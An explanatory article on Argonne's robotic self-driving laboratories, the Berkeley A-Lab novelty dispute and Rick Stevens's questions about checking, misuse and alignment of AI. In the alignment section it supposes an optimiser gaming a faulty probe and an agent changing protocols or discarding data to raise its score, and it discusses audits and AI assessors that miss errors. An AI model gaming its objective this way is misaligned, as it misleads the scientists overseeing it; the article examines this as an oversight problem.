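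Modules can sit on carts 75 centimetres square, each with its own computer, power supply and camera. In Argonne's Rapid Prototyping Lab, eight carts stood around a robot arm on a two-metre rail. People still had to roll the carts into place, although the group planned to have robots do it. The group also built simulated copies of the laboratory, called digital twins, which let researchers try out a procedure before running it on real equipment.

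Vescovi and colleagues tried the design on five applications, using 15 different pieces of equipment. The simplest was a real version of the dye-mixing example, in which an arm carried the plate between the pipetting robot and the camera. Every run used 128 samples, but the group varied how many the robot made at a time, from one to 128.

With batches of one, the program can learn from every sample before it chooses the next, but the arm has to make 128 trips to the camera. With batches of eight, the arm makes 16 trips and the program has 15 chances to learn. A single batch of 128 is the quickest, but the program picks its first batch at random, so it would choose every sample without learning from any. Foster remarked that these systems, unlike people, can perform 1,000 experiments simultaneously, but the software would likewise have to choose all 1,000 before it had any results.

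Breakdowns are another obstacle to scale. Vescovi and colleagues cite error rates in materials experiments of one in 50 to one in 500 samples. A campaign of 10,000 samples would therefore have 20 to 200 errors, and machines are often worse than people at detecting them.

### The RAPID labs in 2026

Researchers now use the Rapid Prototyping Lab for rehearsals. They run the robots with water or nontoxic chemicals, look for anything unexpected and correct the procedure before moving the machines to the RAPID labs, where the real chemicals are.

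RAPID-200 is a lab for materials and chemistry. Its robot arm, about the size of a large table lamp, slides along a rail and puts solutions into analysis instruments. The instruments sit in a glass-walled container the size of a small aquarium. When Argonne described the lab, the robot was making membranes and testing how well they filtered out unwanted substances.

The lab's chemists have also used it to study flow batteries, which store energy in tanks of liquid. The molecules in the liquid have to remain stable for thousands of hours (1,000 hours is about six weeks). RAPID-200 can't shorten that time, but it can monitor samples continuously for weeks and adjust an experiment as it goes. In Argonne National Laboratory's *Q&A with chemist Ilya Shkrob on autonomous discovery at Argonne*, Shkrob says that the team ran thousands of experiments and found some promising molecules. Eventually,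 nothing they tried was any better, which Shkrob takes as a fundamental limit under current conditions. This finding could save other chemists a lot of work, although the search can't rule out better molecules of kinds it didn't include.

Researchers use Argonne's RAPID-350 laboratory to look for peptides that kill antibiotic-resistant microbes. Small robot arms drop microlitres of liquid into trays and move the trays to incubators, and an optical instrument checks whether each sample worked. The results go back into a computer model of the problem. Dion Antonopoulos, who heads the biosciences division, considers this feedback more novel than the automation.

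Argonne says such laboratories could speed up discovery by tens to hundreds of times. In the same account, reprinted in July as AZoM's *Smart Laboratories Use Autonomous Technology to Uncover New Scientific Material* (2026), it says the whole system is "not yet" working faster than a human scientist. Ilke Arslan argues that the robots are useful because they keep working overnight. A robot that works about four times a chemist's hours could take three times as long on every step and still complete more experiments in a week.

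That only works if the robot keeps going. Shkrob lists running for days without human help among the main practical challenges, and describes it as a level of stability the team has yet to reach. Argonne had a slow start, but Sisson reports that Berkeley's A-Lab repeats its cycle about 100 times as fast as a human researcher.

### Learning from scientists and sharing robots

Several newer projects deal with work that Argonne's robots can't yet do. In RoSA, announced in May 2026, researchers will record scientists wearing sensors as they carry out laboratory procedures, then use the recordings to train robots to copy them. The team will also sort common tasks by difficulty and precision to see which need a humanoid robot and which suit a fixed arm, and will test the robots in a virtual laboratory. Nicola Ferrier hopes to make these individual tasks five times as efficient within a year, according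 to Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne researchers to develop learning-based robots as step toward a scientific assistant*. By Amdahl's law, the gain for a whole project would be smaller.

OPAL would use dexterous robots of this kind in biology. It connects Argonne with the Berkeley, Oak Ridge and Pacific Northwest laboratories, and its lead contact is Paul Adams of Berkeley, according to Berkeley Lab's *Foundational AI Models to Accelerate Biological Discovery* (2026). AI agents would design a protein and turn the design into a laboratory plan, and robots would make, purify and test the protein. Argonne National Laboratory's *Orchestrated Platform for Autonomous Laboratories* describes researchers training models and building prototypes of the agents' workflows, but it describes the robots' work mostly in the future tense. One goal is to use microbes to extract critical minerals, much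 like the pilot project Carter and colleagues proposed in 2023.

PoLARIS, a polymer laboratory that outside researchers can use remotely, builds directly on Polybot. The US National Science Foundation is giving the University of Chicago and Argonne $20 million for it. Someone who wanted a polymer of a particular colour could enter the target online, and separate robotic platforms would synthesise candidates, make films and test them. This resembles the rented experiments that Stevens described in 2019, although Xu leads the hardware work. In Automation World's *'AI As Part Of The Brain'*, Xu compares the robots to hands and eyes and AI to part of the brain, and leaves "scientific intent and judgment" to people. Xu's team has shown parts of this process with Polybot but has not yet connected all the steps across several facilities.

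Argonne also leads MAESTRO, one of the four robotics projects that the Department of Energy selected in October 2026. MAESTRO will have a central space for developing robot skills and several working laboratories for testing whether those skills improve with use and transfer to other instruments. A separate project at Brookhaven National Laboratory will stress-test such skills, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Four National Laboratory-Led Selections to Advance Robotics and Automation* (2026). Brookhaven will compile an atlas of robot failures and check whether an experiment's result is scientifically valid, since a robot can complete every movement correctly and still produce a useless sample.

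## The oversight questions Stevens raises

Brookhaven's plan to check whether a robot's result is scientifically valid addresses one of four oversight problems that Stevens has raised in public since 2019. The others are whether a system can detect when it may be wrong, who might misuse it, and whether anyone can make it do what people intend. He has raised them mostly about AI in general and rarely about robotic laboratories.

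### Who checks the output

At ISC 2024, Stevens was discussing AI assistants for scientists, not robots, when he showed a Python program that OpenAI's GPT-4 had written to solve the drift-diffusion equations, which describe how charge moves through a semiconductor. The program ran and gave answers. AIwire reports that he then asked who could check the answers and how many people that would take.

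For electrons moving in one dimension, the current is

J = *qμnE* + *qD* d*n*/d*x*,

where *q* is the size of an electron's charge, *n* is the density of electrons and *E* is the electric field. The mobility *μ* measures how easily the field moves the electrons, and *D* measures how fast they spread out on their own. A program with the wrong sign on the second term would still run and might draw a plausible curve. A physicist could catch the mistake by simulating a device with no voltage across it, where the two terms must cancel and the current must be zero everywhere. This test doesn't require reading the code, but someone has to think of it.

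GPT-4's successors write far better code, and they can also write and run that test. But a model that is wrong about how the device works may make the same mistake in both the program and the test, so Stevens's question still applies.

His own answer has shifted towards using more AI. In his July 2026 talk on agents that reproduce papers, Stevens said that some published papers are wrong and that AI can find the mistakes fairly cheaply. He proposed making such replication part of peer review. His agents used about 20 billion tokens on roughly the first 100 papers, an average of about 200 million each. He next wants 200 to 300 agents to attempt 1,000 papers in ten days, and expects them to reproduce 70% to 85%.

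A journal would need to know what the remaining failures meant. Stevens's agents fail because of proprietary software, paywalls and simulations too big to rerun, as well as real mistakes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 papers contain a serious error and the agents catch them all, but also fail on a fifth of the 950 sound papers. Editors would get 240 warnings, 190 of them false alarms. People would still have to check those 240 papers, though that is much less work than checking all 1,000.

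### The A-Lab dispute

An agent can rerun a simulation, but it needs physical measurements to check a new material. The best-known test of whether a robotic laboratory can judge its own results comes from Berkeley's A-Lab, which has no direct connection to Stevens.

In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported that the A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. AI models trained on published syntheses proposed the first recipes. Robots mixed and heated the powders, ground up the products and recorded how the ground powder scattered X-rays. Two machine-learning models then worked out which compounds each sample contained. The software confirmed their results with automated Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a model of a crystal until its calculated X-ray pattern fits the measured one. When the first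 recipes for a compound failed, another algorithm suggested new ones. Of the 355 recipes, 130 succeeded, meaning that the target made up most of the sample.

Other chemists soon objected. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined 43 products, including two that the Berkeley team had obtained with manual help, and concluded that none was new.

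Much of the dispute is about disorder in crystals. In a crystal with equal numbers of two metals, the atoms might alternate in a fixed pattern or sit at random in the same positions. The calculations behind the A-Lab's targets assumed a fixed pattern, but atoms in real crystals often mix, and X-rays can't always distinguish the two arrangements. Leeman and colleagues think about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably disordered compounds that chemists already knew. They also found the automated refinement unreliable, and one of them, Robert Palgrave, told Chemistry World (2024) that it was at the level of a complete novice.

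Leeman and colleagues warn against looking only for evidence that the target is present. A chemist should also ask whether known compounds would explain the X-ray pattern equally well, because if they would, there is no reason to announce a new compound.

Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, replied that a person could certainly do a better refinement, but that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. This is a fair defence of the experiment, but it doesn't justify calling the materials novel.

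Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues later re-analysed the X-ray patterns by hand. *Author Correction* reports 36 confirmed successes and four inconclusive results. They removed one more compound because the training data had included it by mistake. They also explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science, and the paper's title now refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials".

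The critics therefore largely won the argument about novelty. The two sides still disagree about what the samples contained, since Leeman and colleagues thought the A-Lab had misidentified the vast majority. Independent reviewers assessed the re-analysis, so its figure of 36 is more credible than the original 41.

The A-Lab also suggests an answer to Stevens's question about how many people would be needed to check the results. It ran about 21 experiments a day. If a chemist can carefully analyse two X-ray patterns a day, keeping up would take ten or eleven chemists. The experiments took 17 days, but the correction came about two years after the paper.

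### Whether a system knows it may be wrong

A laboratory would need fewer people to check results if its software could flag its own doubtful ones. In his 2019 keynote, Stevens said that "we need the models to tell us how confident they are", according to HPCwire. He was describing deep learning in general, but in the same talk he wanted such models to choose the few compounds that robots would test, so the need applies to robotic laboratories too.

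He returned to the subject in his 2024 AIwire interview about AI in energy. He compared AI to a baseball player who hits a lot of home runs but also strikes out a lot, and asked how to reduce the strikeouts while keeping the home runs. One approach is uncertainty quantification, in which a model estimates how likely its output is to be wrong. Stevens said that working out whether an output is valid is a huge area of research.

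How much confidence a user should demand depends on the cost of a mistake. If acting on a correct prediction gains *G* and acting on a wrong one loses *L*, it is worth acting when the probability of being right is greater than

*L* / (*G* + *L*).

Suppose a good polymer film is worth 20 times what a failed one costs. The laboratory should then try any recipe with more than about a 5% chance of working. If a wrong decision in a nuclear reactor does 999 times as much harm as a right one does good, the AI must be more than 99.9% sure before acting. Someone would also have to run many thousands of trials to check that the AI is wrong only once in 1,000 times when it reports 99.9% confidence.

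A robotic laboratory can therefore tolerate many failed experiments, provided it recognises them as failures. The A-Lab's models attached probabilities to the compounds they identified, but a model can only divide probability among the possibilities it includes. If nobody has given it the disordered version of a crystal, it may assign a very high probability to the ordered one. Uncertainty quantification is much better at identifying close calls between included possibilities than at detecting omitted ones.

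When AIwire asked how anyone could use AI safely in something like a reactor, Stevens replied that "humans also sometimes get things wrong". He wanted to know how complex systems fail when people make the decisions, and he expected AI to need checks and balances like those that already catch human mistakes. The A-Lab case supports his point, because human authors and *Nature*'s reviewers approved the original claims.

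One advantage of human mistakes is that they vary. A tired technician may spoil one batch, but if 100 laboratories use the same flawed model, they may all misread the same kind of sample, and their agreement will look like confirmation.

### Who could misuse it

Stevens gave his clearest warning about misuse, which concerned AI in general, in written testimony to the Senate energy committee on 7 September 2023. He said that developers would build some future AI models in secret, and that a small group with powerful enough tools could develop a new chemical, biological or cyber threat.

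Joe Manchin, the committee's chairman, described an exercise at MIT in which students without scientific training asked chatbots about causing a pandemic. Within an hour, the chatbots had suggested four pathogens and advised anyone without the laboratory skills to hire a contract research organisation. According to Rev's transcript, *Senate Committee Hearing on AI and U.S. Competitiveness*, Stevens told Manchin that nobody could take the technology back. He wanted the government to learn to detect misuse and limit the damage through laws or technical measures.

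Anna Puglisi of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology was less alarmed by the MIT exercise. She pointed out that going from a genetic sequence to large-scale harm involves a lot of biology.

Later evidence partly supports her. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. But today's models are stronger, and Stevens worried about a small group working together, which might include trained scientists.

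Robots could also weaken Puglisi's argument, because if novices are held back by a lack of practical skill, a robotic laboratory that accepts outside orders might supply it. The chatbots in the MIT exercise had already suggested hiring a laboratory, and in 2019 Stevens had imagined robotic facilities that rent out experiments. He doesn't connect the two in his testimony. He presents robotic laboratories mainly as an opportunity, and adds that the AI running them will often need to work in secure environments. Such security could keep intruders out, but a laboratory for hire would also have to decide which customers to refuse.

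### Whether it will do what people intend

In his answer to Manchin, Stevens also raised alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably act as people intend. He called it a fundamental research problem and told the senators that companies, laboratories and universities all lacked a solution. Here too he was talking about AI models in general.

In a laboratory, an ordinary equipment fault can cause this problem. Suppose an optimiser has to maximise a film's conductivity, and a faulty probe makes torn films look very conductive. The optimiser will learn to make torn films because they score well, but a person looking at the samples would soon notice. An AI agent that can also change the protocol, order chemicals and discard data has many more ways to get a good score without doing what anyone wanted.

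Stevens was also concerned about the number of models to evaluate. He counted more than 100 large language models in circulation in China and more than 1,000 in the United States. NIST, the US standards agency, had a framework for managing AI risk, but he said it relied largely on human evaluators and that a manual process wouldn't scale. He wanted supercomputers and other AI systems to assess the models. In his written testimony, he proposed automating "as much of risk assessment as possible" and offering the methods to regulators.

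Whether this works depends on how similar the assessor is to the system it assesses. Suppose each of two checks misses 10% of errors. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of errors get past both. If they miss the same errors, 10% still get past, and the second check only makes people more confident in the results. In the A-Lab, one algorithm confirmed what others had identified, but people still found four results that the evidence didn't settle.

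Automated assessment also covers only part of the problem. An AI assessor can run thousands of tests for behaviour that someone has described in advance, but the tests won't help much if nobody can describe what people want. Stevens seems to have recognised this, because he asked for research on alignment as well as faster evaluation.

### Little intervention and human oversight

In his 2023 testimony, Stevens called for developers to design AI systems with "human oversight in mind from the start". That same year, the Argonne programme he co-led aimed for a facility that would run with little or no human intervention. These goals are compatible if people set the limits before the robots run the experiments and audit the results afterwards.

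The harder problem is that an audit can reveal that there are errors but still miss most of them. Suppose a facility produces 10,000 results, 1% of them are wrong, and scientists check 500 at random. They have a better than 99% chance of finding at least one error, but they'd expect to find only about five of the 100. The other 95 or so would stay in the data that the AI uses to choose its next experiments.

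Stevens's own agents are a small example of the same arrangement. In the 2026 talk, Stevens said the agents could use about 20 computing systems "with proper supervision" and write code to run on as many as 60,000 GPUs. He limits how much computing time they can use, and at first he restricted their ability to create further agents. When they get stuck, they discuss the problem with him, though he wants to automate as much of that as possible. If he succeeds, his limits will matter more because he'll see less of what the agents do. A robotic laboratory would need similar limits on chemicals, temperatures and purchases.

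His colleagues mostly expect people to keep making the important judgements. Ilya Shkrob, who works on RAPID-200, told Argonne National Laboratory that an autonomous system can adapt to data and guide the next steps, but lacks human intent or judgement. In UChicago Pritzker School of Molecular Engineering's *AI advisor helps self-driving labs share control*, Henry Chan says he wants Polybot's AI adviser to learn from the scientists who use it, which could eventually give them fewer reasons to step in.

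Foster (2026) treats the issue as one of management. His slides include a system by Arvind Ramanathan, Priyanka Setty and others in which AI agents search the literature on peptides, predict their structures, evaluate them and send them to self-driving laboratories for testing. He first observes that everyone wants agents, and asks how the laboratories will manage both the agents and their users.

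People outside Argonne give similar answers. Rob Moore told Oak Ridge National Laboratory that AI will take over repetitive work without pushing scientists out of the loop. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory built a self-correcting AI system that turns a scientist's goals into instructions for a laboratory robot. Rock-Torcivia (2026) reports in *Inside AutoLabs* that the system still needs an expert in the loop.

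*Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight* (2026), an opinion article, argues that the real difficulty is keeping people meaningfully engaged with increasingly opaque AI systems. A person in the loop provides little oversight if they can't follow what the system is doing, as when a scientist approves 1,000 experiments a day without understanding them.

Stevens did discuss robots directly in a 2022 podcast, in a conversation about scientists' fear that AI-driven robotic factories would replace them. According to insideHPC's summary, *Argonne's Rick Stevens on AI for Science (Part 2)* (2022), the response was that AI won't replace scientists, but scientists who use AI will probably replace those who don't. It's unclear from the summary whether Stevens or one of the hosts said this. Andrew Wheeler of Hewlett Packard Enterprise used almost the same line at the Senate hearing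 and said it was common inside his company. The line may reassure scientists who are learning to use AI, but it doesn't address what they'll be responsible for when a robot makes a mistake.

In these talks, interviews and testimony, Stevens hasn't proposed a specific rule for robotic laboratories. He hasn't said which experiments a robot may start without approval, or who must be able to stop it. The biotechnology magazine GEN raises the more practical question of whether companies should document the AI's part in their experiments and report it to regulators.
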